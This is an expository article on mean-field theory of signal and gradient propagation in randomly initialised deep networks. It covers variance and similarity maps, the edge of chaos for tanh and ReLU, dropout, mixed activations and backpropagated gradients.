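# Signal and gradient propagation in deep random networks: mean-field theory from multilayer perceptrons to transformers

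## Random initialisation and the wide-network approximation

Signal propagation theory describes how information passes through a deep neural network before training. A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which uses many adjustable numbers, the weights and biases, to turn a list of numbers into a new list for the next layer. Training starts from random weights and biases and tunes them on examples. The spread of the random values largely determines whether a network with many layers can learn at all. The theory is a mean-field theory in the physicist's sense because it replaces the joint effect of many neurons on one neuron with an average. This simplification leads to predictions for the size of the signal in every layer, how far apart two different inputs remain, and the size of the gradients that drive training. The predictions are exact for infinitely wide networks and approximate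 for real ones.

### What a deep network computes

The plainest architecture is the fully connected feedforward network, in which information flows one way, from input to output, and every neuron takes input from all neurons of the layer below. Its depth L is the number of layers and its width N the number of neurons in each. Neuron i of layer ℓ computes

zᵢ(ℓ) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ(ℓ) φ(zⱼ(ℓ−1)) + bᵢ(ℓ)

Here Wᵢⱼ(ℓ) is the weight on the connection from neuron j of the layer below to neuron i, and bᵢ(ℓ) is neuron i's bias, which does not depend on the input. The weighted sum zᵢ(ℓ) is the neuron's pre-activation. The activation function φ is a fixed function applied to each pre-activation separately. Common choices are tanh, which maps every number into the range from −1 to 1, and ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If φ were linear, adding layers would not let the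 network represent more functions, because a stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer. The first layer uses the raw input x in place of φ(z).

Training lowers a loss E, a number that measures the network's error on the examples. It does so by gradient descent: compute how E changes with each weight, then move each weight a little in the direction that reduces E. Backpropagation is the algorithm that computes these derivatives, starting at the output and working back. Write δᵢ(ℓ) for the derivative of E with respect to the pre-activation zᵢ(ℓ). The chain rule gives

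δᵢ(ℓ) = φ′(zᵢ(ℓ)) Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ(ℓ+1) δⱼ(ℓ+1)

and the derivative of E with respect to the weight Wᵢⱼ(ℓ) is δᵢ(ℓ) φ(zⱼ(ℓ−1)). A weight therefore learns only if a usable signal reaches it from below and a usable error reaches it from above.

Networks start from random weights so that neurons in the same layer can learn different things. If all weights started at the same value, and all biases did too, every neuron in a hidden layer would compute the same number and receive the same update from backpropagation, so the neurons would remain identical throughout training. The usual method draws each weight independently from a distribution with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, where N is the width of the layer below, and each bias from one with mean zero and variance σ_b². Each neuron sums N weighted inputs, so without the division by N, the typical size of its pre-activation would grow with N. A deep network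 therefore starts out as a random function, as Caesar (2026) writes in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, and σ_w² and σ_b² determine what kind of random function it is.

### Why depth makes the scale matter

If each layer multiplies the squared size of a signal by 0.9, about 35% of the squared size remains after 10 layers, which is harmless, but only about 0.003% remains after 100. With a factor of 1.1, the squared size grows nearly 14,000 times over 100 layers. For it to end within a factor of ten of its initial value after 100 layers, the average factor per layer must be between roughly 0.977 and 1.023. The same arithmetic applies to the backpropagated error.

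*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared two initialisations for ReLU networks used in image recognition. The older one had been derived for linear neurons, and its weight variance was half that of the new one. Because ReLU sets about half of the pre-activations to zero, the squared gradient halves at every layer under the older rule. Over 22 layers, this shrinks the gradient by a factor of about 2,000. The 22-layer network still trained, but its error began to fall later than with the new initialisation. Over 30 layers, the factor is about 33,000, and training stalled completely, even with more training time. The same 30-layer network converged with the new initialisation.

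*Random Walk Initialization for Training Very Deep Feedforward Networks* (Sussillo and Abbott, 2014) traces the recognition of vanishing gradients to work by Hochreiter in 1991 and by Bengio and colleagues soon after. Those analyses concerned recurrent networks, which apply much the same matrix repeatedly. Sussillo and Abbott point out that in a feedforward network, backpropagation multiplies the error by a different random matrix at each layer. This helps theoretical analysis because the new randomness at each layer makes averaging possible.

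A constant factor of 0.9 is a simplification. The real factor depends on φ, σ_w², σ_b² and the size of the signal, and computing it requires describing a whole layer of random neurons with a few numbers.

### The Gaussian approximation

Send two inputs x and x′ through the same random network and call their pre-activations z and z′. These definitions summarise a layer:

- the variance q(ℓ) = (1/N) Σᵢ zᵢ(ℓ)², the mean square of the signal's entries;
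- the overlap p(ℓ) = (1/N) Σᵢ zᵢ(ℓ) z′ᵢ(ℓ), the mean product of the two signals' entries;
- the similarity c(ℓ) = p(ℓ)/q(ℓ), which is 1 for identical signals and 0 for perpendicular ones.

The last definition assumes that both signals have the same q; otherwise the denominator is √(q q′). The difference rarely matters for long. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) found in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* that q in tanh networks often settles to a common value within about four layers. Once both signals have the same q, the squared distance between them, averaged over neurons, is 2(q − p), or 2q(1 − c).

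Now hold the layer below fixed and look at a single neuron. Its pre-activation is a sum of N terms, each a random weight times a fixed activation, plus a random bias. The central limit theorem makes such a sum Gaussian when N is large, whatever the distribution of the individual weights. Its mean is zero and its variance is

σ_w² · (1/N) Σⱼ φ(zⱼ(ℓ−1))² + σ_b²

Two neurons in the same layer have separate weights, so they are independent if the activations of the layer below are held fixed. Otherwise they are slightly dependent, because both receive those same activations. This dependence enters only through the average over j in the formula above. As N grows, that average converges to its expected value by the law of large numbers, and the dependence disappears. Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, notes that Radford Neal, who founded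 this line of work, overlooked this dependence in his thesis.

This argument has a gap from the second layer on. The simple form of the law of large numbers needs independent terms, but the pre-activations zⱼ(ℓ−1) inside the average are slightly dependent at any finite width. Most of Hanin's proof is devoted to showing that this dependence is weak enough for the average to still converge.

Once the average equals its expectation, the layer below matters only through its own q and p:

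q(ℓ) = σ_w² E[φ(u)²] + σ_b²

p(ℓ) = σ_w² E[φ(u) φ(u′)] + σ_b²

where u and u′ are Gaussian variables with mean zero, variance q(ℓ−1) and covariance p(ℓ−1), and E denotes the average over them. The bias variance adds to the overlap as well as to the variance because both inputs pass through the same network and so receive the same biases. Larger biases make two signals more alike.

For an identity activation and no biases, the first equation reduces to q(ℓ) = σ_w² q(ℓ−1), so σ_w² = 0.9 reproduces the decay in the earlier example. For ReLU, E[φ(u)²] is half of q(ℓ−1), which is the halving that He and colleagues cancelled. For tanh, the average has no simple closed form, but it is a one-dimensional integral that is quick to compute numerically.

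A network with 100 layers of 1,000 neurons has about 100 million weights, but in the wide-network approximation two numbers per layer, a variance and a covariance, describe how it transforms a pair of inputs with equal norm. A larger set of inputs requires only the variance for each input and the covariance for each pair, because these determine a Gaussian distribution with mean zero.

### Assumptions

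The weights must be independent of one another and of the biases, but they need not be Gaussian. Hanin's theorem requires only that they have mean zero, the variance given above and finite higher moments. The biases do have to be Gaussian, because each neuron has a single bias rather than a sum of N of them, so the central limit theorem does not apply.

The wide-network approximation takes the width N to infinity first, with the depth L fixed. In a real network, the average over a layer differs from its expectation by a relative amount of order 1/√N, a few per cent for a thousand neurons, and these errors add up from layer to layer. According to *Dropout Universality* (2026), the first layer is exactly Gaussian at any width if the weights are Gaussian, while departures from Gaussianity start in the second layer and grow roughly with the ratio L/N. This ratio is 0.01 for a 100-layer network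 of width 10,000. At width 100 it is 1, and there is little reason to trust the infinite-width formulas.

The weights are independent only before training, because the first gradient step makes them depend on the data and on each other. Hanin defends studying untrained networks because they are the initial condition of training. Hanin adds that in some very wide networks no single weight needs to move far to fit the data, so the initial statistics keep much of their influence. This second argument holds only in certain regimes, and Hanin notes several important caveats about size and initialisation.

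### Where the idea came from

Mean-field theory was applied to random recurrent networks before layered ones. In 1988 Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers used a mean-field theory, exact for infinite N, to analyse a network of N units in which each unit's activity decays while the other units drive it through random couplings of variance 1/N, multiplied by a gain g. As Pazó (2024) restates the result in *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network*, the behaviour changes sharply at g = 1 when φ is tanh. Below this threshold all activity dies out, and above it the network is chaotic. Just above the threshold, nearby trajectories separate at a rate of about (g − 1)²/2. In one random network of 1,000 units, Pazó found that the silent state lost its stability at g = 1.006, close to the infinite-size threshold. The 1988 analysis contributed the method and the transition,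 and its g² plays the same part as σ_w² in a layered network.

In 1994, Neal took a Bayesian approach to neural networks and asked what distribution over functions results from putting a probability distribution on the weights before seeing data. He showed that for one hidden layer, this distribution converges to a Gaussian process as the number of hidden neurons goes to infinity. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Neal did not give a covariance formula, but Williams later derived formulas for particular activation functions in *Computing with infinite networks*.

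In 2016, Poole and colleagues drew on physicists' dynamical mean-field theory to study untrained deep networks with random weights. They followed pairs of inputs through the layers, treating depth as time, and derived recursions for the variance and overlap. These recursions showed an order-to-chaos transition in the plane of σ_w² and σ_b², and their predictions closely matched simulations of tanh networks of width 1,000. The paper also examined expressivity, meaning how complicated a function a deep network can compute, and showed that in the chaotic phase the curvature of a simple curve of inputs grows exponentially with depth.

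*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) starts from the mean-field approximation derived above, which replaces each pre-activation with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. It derives the number of layers over which a signal keeps its information and extends the calculation to gradients. Schoenholz and colleagues also trained networks of many depths on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard sets of small images. Networks could be trained when their depth was not much larger than the predicted number of layers.

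A year later, Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017) extended the Bayesian approach to deep networks in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*. They applied the central limit theorem layer by layer, taking the first width to infinity, then the second, and so on, and obtained the same recursion as Poole and Schoenholz. They also trained finite networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose accuracy approached that of the corresponding Gaussian process as the width increased. Hanin's later proof takes all widths to infinity together, which Hanin considers the more natural limit and the better starting point for finite-width corrections.

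### What a transformer adds

A plain feedforward network processes each input separately, and p measures the similarity between the activations from two separate runs. A transformer, the architecture of most language models, processes a whole sequence of tokens at once. Tokens are pieces of text, each with its own vector, and the attention layers replace each token's vector with a weighted average over the vectors in the sequence. Because this mixes the tokens, the similarity to track is between tokens of the same sequence, as Giorlandino and Goldt (2025) do in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*.

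The weights in that average are a further difficulty. Each attention layer computes them from the tokens themselves, with random matrices, and scales them to sum to one, so they are not independent random numbers like the entries of W. The central limit theorem for a neuron's N inputs does not cover such an average. Giorlandino and Goldt regard the exact treatment of attention as the main obstacle to a theory of transformers, and they take both the sequence length and the width to infinity.

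Transformers also apply layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which rescales each token's vector to a standard length. This resets q to the same value each time, so tokens then differ only in the directions of their vectors. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the random weights. The small fully connected networks between attention layers process one token at a time, and the recursions for q and p apply to them unchanged.

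## How the size and similarity of signals change with depth

A deep network applies the recursions for q and p once per layer. After many layers, q and p depend less on the input than on the recursions' fixed point. The number of layers the recursions take to converge limits how far information about the input can travel.

### The variance map

The recursion for q requires an average over a Gaussian variable of variance q. Such a variable can be written √q ζ, where ζ is a standard Gaussian (mean zero, variance one), so the average becomes an ordinary integral. Write ∫Dζ for the integral over ζ weighted by the density e^(−ζ²/2)/√(2π). The next layer's variance is then F(q), with

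F(q) = σ_w² ∫Dζ φ(√q ζ)² + σ_b²

This function is the variance map. A value q* with F(q*) = q* is a fixed point, so a signal of that size stays the same size from layer to layer.

For tanh, the graph of F starts at height σ_b² when q = 0, rises, and bends downward. It stays below σ_w² + σ_b² because tanh² is always less than 1. With nonzero biases, the graph therefore crosses the line y = q exactly once, and every signal moves toward that crossing, whatever its initial size. Without biases, q = 0 is always a fixed point, and the slope of F there is σ_w². If σ_w² is at most 1, every signal shrinks to zero. If σ_w² is greater than 1, a second fixed point appears above zero, and small signals grow toward it while large ones shrink toward it.

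### The similarity map and χ₁

The size of a tanh signal settles within a few layers, so both inputs can be given the variance q*. Two Gaussian variables with variance q* and similarity c can be built from independent standard Gaussians ζ₁ and ζ₂:

u = √q* ζ₁ and u′ = √q* (c ζ₁ + √(1−c²) ζ₂)

Their covariance is q*c, as required. Dividing the recursion for the overlap p by q* gives the similarity map, which takes c to

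f(c) = (1/q*) [σ_w² ∫Dζ₁Dζ₂ φ(u) φ(u′) + σ_b²]

At c = 1 the two variables coincide, and the bracket becomes F(q*) = q*. So f(1) = 1, and identical inputs stay identical. The important question is whether nearly identical inputs move together or apart with depth.

The next layer's squared distance, averaged over neurons, is σ_w² E[(φ(u) − φ(u′))²]. The biases drop out because both inputs receive the same ones. When u and u′ are close, φ(u) − φ(u′) is approximately φ′(u)(u − u′), and the difference u − u′ is independent of u to leading order. The average therefore splits into a product, and one layer multiplies the squared distance by

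χ₁ = σ_w² ∫Dζ φ′(√q* ζ)²

The squared distance equals 2q*(1 − c), so one layer also multiplies a small 1 − c by χ₁, which makes χ₁ the slope of f at c = 1. At other values of c, Price's theorem, a standard identity for Gaussian averages, gives the slope f′(c) = σ_w² E[φ′(u)φ′(u′)].

Whether f has a second fixed point also depends on χ₁, its slope at c = 1. For c between 0 and 1, f is a power series in c with no negative coefficients, so its graph curves upward whenever φ is not linear. If χ₁ is at most 1, then f(c) > c for every c in this range below 1, and every pair of inputs with c ≥ 0 moves toward c = 1. If χ₁ exceeds 1, then f(c) < c just below c = 1, so f must have another fixed point at some lower value c*, which attracts every pair that is not identical.

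### The phase diagram of tanh networks

In a plot of σ_b² against σ_w² for tanh, the line χ₁ = 1 starts on the horizontal axis at σ_w² = 1 and rises to the right. The ordered phase lies above and to the left of this line, and the chaotic phase lies below and to the right. Larger biases favour order because both signals share them and because they raise q*, which pushes more neurons into the flat parts of tanh, where φ′ is small.

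The table illustrates the pattern along the horizontal line σ_b² = 0.05, with values computed by numerically integrating the two maps. ξ_q and ξ_c are the depth scales of size and similarity, derived in the next subsection.

| σ_w² | q* | χ₁ | c* | ξ_q (layers) | ξ_c (layers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 1 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| 1.76 | 0.57 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | infinite |
| 3.75 | 2.0 | 1.31 | 0.19 | 0.9 | 7.4 |

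In the first row, each layer removes about a quarter of the squared distance between two similar inputs. In the last row, each layer adds about a third to it until the correlation between the inputs approaches c* = 0.19. Poole and colleagues describe this fixed point as a balance between the shared biases and the combined effect of the weights and nonlinearity, which push inputs apart. As σ_w² grows further, c* falls toward 0. Without biases, f(0) = 0 for tanh, so c* is 0 throughout the chaotic phase and different inputs end up perpendicular.

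Deep networks lose information about their inputs in both phases. An ordered network sends all inputs to nearly the same output. *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* (Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau, 2019) plots the output of 20-layer ordered networks of width 300 for inputs from a square, and the surfaces are almost flat. A chaotic network brings the correlation between any two distinct inputs to the same value c*, however similar the inputs were. In the limit of infinite width and depth, its output is discontinuous everywhere.

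### Two depth scales

How quickly a network forgets depends on how fast q and c approach their fixed points. Suppose the variance differs from q* by a small amount ε. Then √(q* + ε) is about √q* + ε/(2√q*), so φ² changes by about ε ζ φφ′/√q*. Averaging gives

F(q* + ε) ≈ q* + ε (σ_w²/√q*) ∫Dζ ζ φφ′

with φ and φ′ evaluated at √q* ζ. Gaussian integration by parts replaces the factor ζ with a derivative of what follows it, which produces √q* (φ′² + φφ″). The slope of the variance map is therefore

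F′(q*) = χ₁ + σ_w² ∫Dζ φφ″

Near the fixed point q*, each layer multiplies the deviation from q* by F′(q*), so the deviation decays as e^(−ℓ/ξ_q) with ξ_q = −1/ln F′(q*). The same argument applied to the similarity gives ξ_c = −1/ln f′(c*), which in the ordered phase is −1/ln χ₁. Schoenholz and colleagues derived both scales.

At the edge of chaos χ₁ = 1, so ξ_c is infinite. The scale ξ_q has an extra term, φφ″, which is negative for tanh because the curve bends down where it is positive and up where it is negative, so ξ_q stays finite. A signal that is too large falls on the flatter parts of tanh and shrinks back, even at χ₁ = 1. No comparable effect returns the similarity of two nearly identical inputs to an earlier value.

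This asymmetry weakens at the bottom end of the edge. Near σ_w² = 1 and σ_b² = 0, the signal is so small that tanh is almost linear. Caesar gives 1 − F′ ≈ 2q* there, so ξ_q ≈ 1/(2q*). At the end point, the signal size falls as 1/(2ℓ) rather than exponentially.

Schoenholz and colleagues checked the formulas by iterating the maps from q = 0.8 and c = 0.6, for σ_w² between 0.1 and 3.0 and σ_b² between 0.01 and 0.3. They fitted an exponential to each approach to a fixed point, and the fitted scales agreed well with the predicted ones. This check used only the maps. Poole and colleagues compared the maps with simulated networks, in which the similarity typically needed about 20 layers to approach its fixed point, five times as many as the size did.

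### Computing the edge of chaos

Finding the edge looks like a search, since χ₁ depends on q*, which in turn depends on both variances. Caesar avoids the search by choosing q* first. The conditions χ₁ = 1 and F(q*) = q* are then two linear equations in σ_w² and σ_b², with the solution

σ_w² = 1 / ∫Dζ φ′(√q* ζ)²

σ_b² = q* − σ_w² ∫Dζ φ(√q* ζ)²

For tanh with q* = 0.5, numerical integration gives averages of 0.5924 for φ′² and 0.2737 for φ². The weight variance is therefore 1/0.5924 = 1.688, and the bias variance is 0.5 − 1.688 × 0.2737 = 0.038. At this point F′ is 0.548, so ξ_q is about 1.7 layers while ξ_c is infinite. Raising q* to 0.57 gives the edge point in the table, and q* of about 0.77 gives σ_w² = 1.95 and σ_b² = 0.09, a point that Caesar uses for simulations. For small q* the curve rises very slowly from the horizontal axis, with σ_b² ≈ (4/3) q*³.

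To fix the bias variance instead, one can use an algorithm from Hayou and colleagues. It starts from q = 0 and repeatedly replaces q with σ_b² plus the ratio of the average of φ² to the average of φ′², until q stops changing. The required σ_w² is then 1 over the average of φ′². They also proved that for tanh and similar bounded functions, the edge contains a point for every bias variance.

The smooth activation functions Swish, φ(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)), and the closely related GELU behave differently from tanh here. Their average of φφ″ is positive when q is small, so the slope F′ is above 1 on the lower part of the line χ₁ = 1 and the fixed point there repels signals. Caesar finds that a deep GELU network started below q* ≈ 3.6 drifts to large signals, where GELU acts like ReLU.

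### ReLU

Schoenholz and colleagues left out unbounded activation functions such as ReLU because the variance map can lack a fixed point. For ReLU the map is a straight line:

F(q) = (σ_w²/2) q + σ_b²

The ReLU derivative φ′ is 1 for half of all pre-activations and 0 for the other half, so χ = σ_w²/2 at every signal size. If σ_w² is below 2 and the biases are not zero, q settles at σ_b²/(1 − σ_w²/2), and the slopes of both maps equal σ_w²/2. The scales ξ_q and ξ_c are then equal, which *Dropout Universality* gives as one reason why ReLU networks tolerate initialisations that are only roughly critical. If σ_w² is above 2, q grows exponentially with depth. If σ_w² equals 2, each layer adds σ_b² to q, so q stays bounded only if the biases are zero.

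Hayou and colleagues concluded that ReLU's edge of chaos is the single point σ_w² = 2, σ_b² = 0. Each input keeps its initial size at this point, so q has no common limit. Under the usual definition, ReLU would therefore have no edge of chaos, and they call the point a weak edge of chaos instead. The distinction does not affect the similarity map. He and colleagues had already proposed this weight variance, but had not examined what happens to the similarity.

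The similarity map has a closed form at this point. By Price's theorem, f′(c) is twice the probability that two Gaussian variables with similarity c are both positive, which is

f′(c) = 1/2 + arcsin(c)/π

Integrating and using f(1) = 1 gives

f(c) = (1/π)[c arcsin(c) + √(1 − c²)] + c/2

*On the Selection of Initialization and Activation Function for Deep Neural Networks* (Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau, 2018) derives the formula for how a ReLU layer changes the similarity c of two signals, and credits it to earlier work by Cho and Saul. Two perpendicular inputs (c = 0) have similarity 1/π ≈ 0.318 after one layer, and 0.494, 0.605, 0.681 and 0.736 after the next four. ReLU produces only non-negative activations, so even perpendicular signals have activation vectors with positive similarity.

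In a ReLU network without biases, σ_w² multiplies both the overlap and the variance, so it cancels from their ratio and the similarity follows the same map at any weight variance. ReLU networks therefore have no counterpart of the tanh chaotic phase, in which pairs settle at a c* below 1. Above σ_w² = 2, the distance between two signals grows, but only because both signals grow, and their directions still converge.

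### Slow compression on the edge

When ξ_c is infinite, similarities still change with depth, but without exponential decay. At χ₁ = 1, the graph of f touches the line f(c) = c at c = 1 and lies above it everywhere else, so each layer raises c a little.

Write ε for 1 − c. For a smooth activation function, the second derivative of f at c = 1 is σ_w² q* E[φ″²]. Expanding f to second order on the edge gives

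ε(ℓ+1) = ε(ℓ) − κ ε(ℓ)², with κ = ½ σ_w² q* E[φ″²]

When ε changes slowly, this is nearly the differential equation dε/dℓ = −κε², which means that 1/ε grows by κ at every layer:

1/ε(ℓ) = 1/ε(0) + κℓ

At large depth, ε is close to 1/(κℓ), regardless of its value at the input. Hayou and colleagues proved this 1/depth law in 2019 for a class of activation functions that includes tanh, Swish and ELU (a smoothed version of ReLU).

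ReLU has a kink at zero, where its second derivative is infinite, so the expansion needs a different power. Near c = 1, arcsin(1 − ε) is about π/2 − √(2ε), so the slope of f is about 1 − √(2ε)/π. Integrating gives

ε(ℓ+1) = ε(ℓ) − k ε(ℓ)^(3/2), with k = 2√2/(3π) ≈ 0.300

*Dropout Universality* explains the power 3/2 by counting neurons. When two signals are nearly alike, their pre-activations differ by an amount of order √ε, so a fraction of order √ε of the neurons receives a positive value from one signal and a negative value from the other. Only these neurons contribute to the correction, each with a squared difference of order ε, so the correction is of order ε^(3/2).

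For small ε, ε^(3/2) is much larger than ε², so ReLU compresses faster. Here 1/√ε grows by k/2, or about 0.15, at every layer. At large depth this leads to

ε ≈ 4/(k²ℓ²) = 9π²/(2ℓ²) ≈ 44/ℓ²

which is the 1/depth² law. After 100 layers, two inputs that began perpendicular have a similarity of about 0.996.

Depth reduces the relative difference in ε between pairs of inputs. If one pair starts at ε = 0.1 and another at ε = 0.01, then after 100 layers at the tanh point with q* = 0.5, where κ is about 0.137, their values are 0.042 and 0.0088. The tenfold difference has shrunk to roughly fivefold. After 100 layers of the ReLU network, the values are 0.0030 and 0.0016, less than a twofold difference.

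A very deep ReLU network is therefore close to degenerate even at its best initialisation. *On the Selection of Initialization* points out that ReLU preserves each input's length but aligns all directions, so the output approaches a constant times the input's length. A simulated network with 20 layers of 100 neurons already showed this tendency. *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2023) treats it as a general hazard of depth, since networks under standard initialisations approach a random constant function as they get deeper.

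Smooth activation functions, unlike ReLU, allow the compression to be slowed, because their edge is a curve and κ varies along it. For tanh, κ is about 2q*² when q* is small, so moving down the curve toward σ_b² = 0 makes the compression arbitrarily slow. Hayou and colleagues put 1/κ at about 50 layers for σ_b = 0.05. But q* also goes to zero, so the pre-activations stay in the nearly linear part of tanh, where extra layers add little.

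### Why dropout removes the critical point

Dropout sets a random subset of activations to zero on each training pass so that the network does not come to rely on particular ones. Let ρ be the probability that an activation is kept. (Schoenholz and colleagues use ρ the same way but call it the dropout rate.) Dividing the kept activations by ρ leaves each activation's mean unchanged.

Multiply each activation by a random mask m, equal to 1 with probability ρ and 0 otherwise, and divide by ρ. The variance recursion contains the square of a masked activation, and since m² = m, the average of m²/ρ² is 1/ρ. The overlap recursion contains the product of two activations with separate masks m and m′, and the average of mm′/ρ² is 1. Hence

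q(ℓ+1) = (σ_w²/ρ) E[φ(u)²] + σ_b²

p(ℓ+1) = σ_w² E[φ(u)φ(u′)] + σ_b²

For a single input, dropout merely acts like a larger weight variance. For a pair, the variance gains a factor that the overlap does not. Two identical inputs at the fixed point, c = 1, therefore have a similarity of 1 − h after one layer, with

h = ((1 − ρ)/ρ) σ_w² E[φ(u)²] / q*

This is positive for any ρ below 1, so c = 1 is no longer a fixed point. The masks are independent, so they remove different neurons on the two passes. Two identical inputs would stay identical if they shared one mask.

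The edge of chaos is the line where the fixed point c = 1 changes from attracting to repelling. Dropout removes that fixed point, so no sharp line remains. Schoenholz and colleagues found that with dropout, c* falls smoothly as σ_w² increases, without a sudden departure from 1, and ξ_c stays finite everywhere.

Even a little dropout changes c* and ξ_c substantially. At the tanh point with q* = 0.5, switching off 1% of the activations makes h about 0.009. Solving the maps with this change gives c* ≈ 0.75 instead of 1 and ξ_c ≈ 16 layers instead of infinity. The shift is so large because f is almost parallel to the line f(c) = c near the edge, so lowering f slightly moves their intersection a long way.

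*Dropout Universality* derives how ξ_c depends on h. Let m now stand for 1 − c*. For a smooth activation function on the edge, compression and dropout balance when κm² = h. The map's slope at the new fixed point is 1 − 2κm, so ξ_c ≈ 1/(2√(κh)), and dropout must fall by a factor of four to double the depth scale. For ReLU, the balance is km^(3/2) = h and ξ_c scales as h^(−1/3), so dropout must fall by a factor of eight to double the depth scale. With 1% dropout and σ_w² = 2, the ReLU map gives c* ≈ 0.90 and a depth scale of about six layers.

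These scales govern forward signals, and the same c* enters the similarity of the gradients of two inputs.

### Mixing two activation functions

The choice so far is between a smooth function whose edge forces q toward a particular value and ReLU, which preserves signals of every size but has a kink. The kink is an obstacle for methods that need second derivatives, such as solving differential equations by differentiating the network itself. *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (Lesser and Chowdhury, 2026) proposes getting ReLU's behaviour from smooth neurons by combining two activation functions with opposite faults.

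*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) groups activation functions into universality classes, whose members behave alike after many layers at criticality, whatever their detailed shape. ReLU belongs to a scale-invariant class, in which the growth factors for the size of a signal, q, and for the distance between signals are equal and do not depend on q. Tanh and Swish belong to two other classes. Without biases, and with σ_w² set so that the variance map has slope 1 at q = 0, q shrinks as 1/(2ℓ) with depth ℓ for tanh and grows for Swish.

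In the mixed network each neuron draws its activation function once, at initialisation: Swish with probability s and tanh otherwise. In a wide layer the average of φ² is then the weighted average of the two separate averages. For small q these are

- tanh: q − 2q² + (17/3)q³
- Swish: q/4 + (3/16)q² − (5/32)q³

The q² terms cause the shrinking and the growing, and they cancel when (3/16)s = 2(1 − s), so s = 32/35 (about 0.91). The matching weight variance is 35/11 (about 3.18). If every neuron instead applied a weighted sum of the two functions, the formula would be more complicated, because squaring the sum produces cross terms between tanh and Swish.

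Lesser and Chowdhury simulated networks with 20 layers of 500 neurons and inputs of variance 1. The signal's size stayed constant with depth at a Swish share s of about 0.83, shrank at smaller shares and grew at larger ones. Both growth factors stayed close to 1 at the same share, and the rate at which nearby inputs separate changed sign there. The number of layers needed before the signal visibly shrinks or grows increased as 1/|s − 0.83|, so the choice of s has little effect in shallow networks. They also trained networks on two small image sets and found the best accuracy at an intermediate share, but these networks had only two hidden layers, so the results provide little evidence about a theory of depth. Mixing tanh with ReLU produces no such balance, because ReLU has no q² term to offset that of tanh, and any share of tanh neurons eventually makes the signal shrink.

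The gap between 0.91 and 0.83 comes from the size of the inputs, measured by their variance q. At the critical share, the remaining q³ term is positive, so the critical share of Swish falls as q grows. Lesser and Chowdhury write that it rises, but their own formula and simulations show the opposite. To first order, the critical share is 0.914 − 0.313q. For q = 0.05 this gives 0.90, and their simulation gave 0.89. For q = 1 it gives 0.60, far from the simulated 0.83, because the expansion holds only for small q.

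The mixture is also only partly comparable to ReLU because its behavior depends on q. At s = 32/35 it preserves the size of a small signal up to a correction of order q³, but in the same expansion the squared distance between nearby inputs is multiplied by 1 + 2q/11, which is slightly on the chaotic side. ReLU preserves signals of every size, but in a mixture with the Swish share set for inputs of variance 1, inputs of variance 0.05 shrink with depth.

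## How gradients change with depth

The maps for q and c describe how signals change from the input to the output. Training also depends on the errors δ, which propagate from the output back to the input. The growth factor χ₁ determines whether these errors shrink or grow, just as it determines whether two nearby inputs converge or separate.

### The backward recursion

Let g(ℓ) be the mean square of the errors in layer ℓ. To find how g changes, square both sides of the backpropagation formula, δᵢ(ℓ) = φ′(zᵢ(ℓ)) Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ(ℓ+1) δⱼ(ℓ+1), and average over the random weights. The cross terms contain two different weights and average to zero, because every weight has mean zero. Each of the N remaining terms contributes (σ_w²/N) g(ℓ+1), so

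g(ℓ) = σ_w² E[φ′(u)²] g(ℓ+1) = χ₁ g(ℓ+1)

where u is Gaussian with variance q*. Counting down from the output, g(ℓ) = χ₁^(L−ℓ) g(L). If the layers differ in width, the factor per layer is χ₁ times the width of layer ℓ+1 divided by the width of layer ℓ.

The gradient with respect to a weight is an error times an activation. The mean square activation hardly varies between layers once q has settled, so the squared weight gradients change with depth in nearly the same way as g. For the ordered tanh network with σ_w² = 1.00 and σ_b² = 0.05, χ₁ is 0.76, and 100 layers reduce the squared gradient to about a trillionth of its value. For the chaotic network with σ_w² = 3.75, χ₁ is 1.31, and 100 layers increase the squared gradient by a factor of several hundred billion.

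The derivation uses only the variance of the errors, so it does not require them to be Gaussian. They are not Gaussian even in very wide networks, because each error is a nearly Gaussian sum multiplied by φ′. For ReLU, about half of the errors are exactly zero.

The average above treats the weights W(ℓ+1) as independent of the errors δ(ℓ+1), which is not justified without a further assumption. The errors depend on the weights through the forward pass, because δⱼ(ℓ+1) contains φ′(zⱼ(ℓ+1)) and zⱼ(ℓ+1) depends on Wⱼᵢ(ℓ+1). Schoenholz and colleagues assumed that backpropagation uses an independent copy of the weights. This is the gradient-independence assumption.

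Schoenholz and colleagues had no proof that the assumption behind their prediction was safe, so they tested the prediction. They built random networks of 240 layers and width 300, computed the loss on MNIST, and measured the squared gradient in every layer for σ_w² between 1 and 4. The squared gradient fell or rose exponentially with depth over many orders of magnitude, and the fitted depth scales agreed well with the predicted 1/|ln χ₁|, except near the edge of chaos. The researchers attribute the exceptions mainly to finite width, which is plausible because the predicted trend is flat at the edge and random fluctuations can easily hide it. The networks had a depth-to-width ratio of 0.8, far from the infinite-width limit, so this was a fairly demanding test.

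### One matrix product, two directions

It is no accident that χ₁ appears in both directions. Add a small vector v to the pre-activations of layer ℓ. The next layer's pre-activations then change by W(ℓ+1) D(ℓ) v, where D(ℓ) is the diagonal matrix with entries φ′(zᵢ(ℓ)). Repeating this up to the output gives a change of Jv, with

J = W(L) D(L−1) ⋯ W(ℓ+1) D(ℓ)

This matrix is the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every pre-activation in layer ℓ. By the chain rule, the errors are δ(ℓ) = Jᵀ δ(L), where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged. A forward perturbation and a backward gradient therefore pass through the same product of matrices. J multiplies the squared length of a vector in a random direction by (1/N) Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼ² on average. This sum is the same for Jᵀ, so the backward factor is the same.

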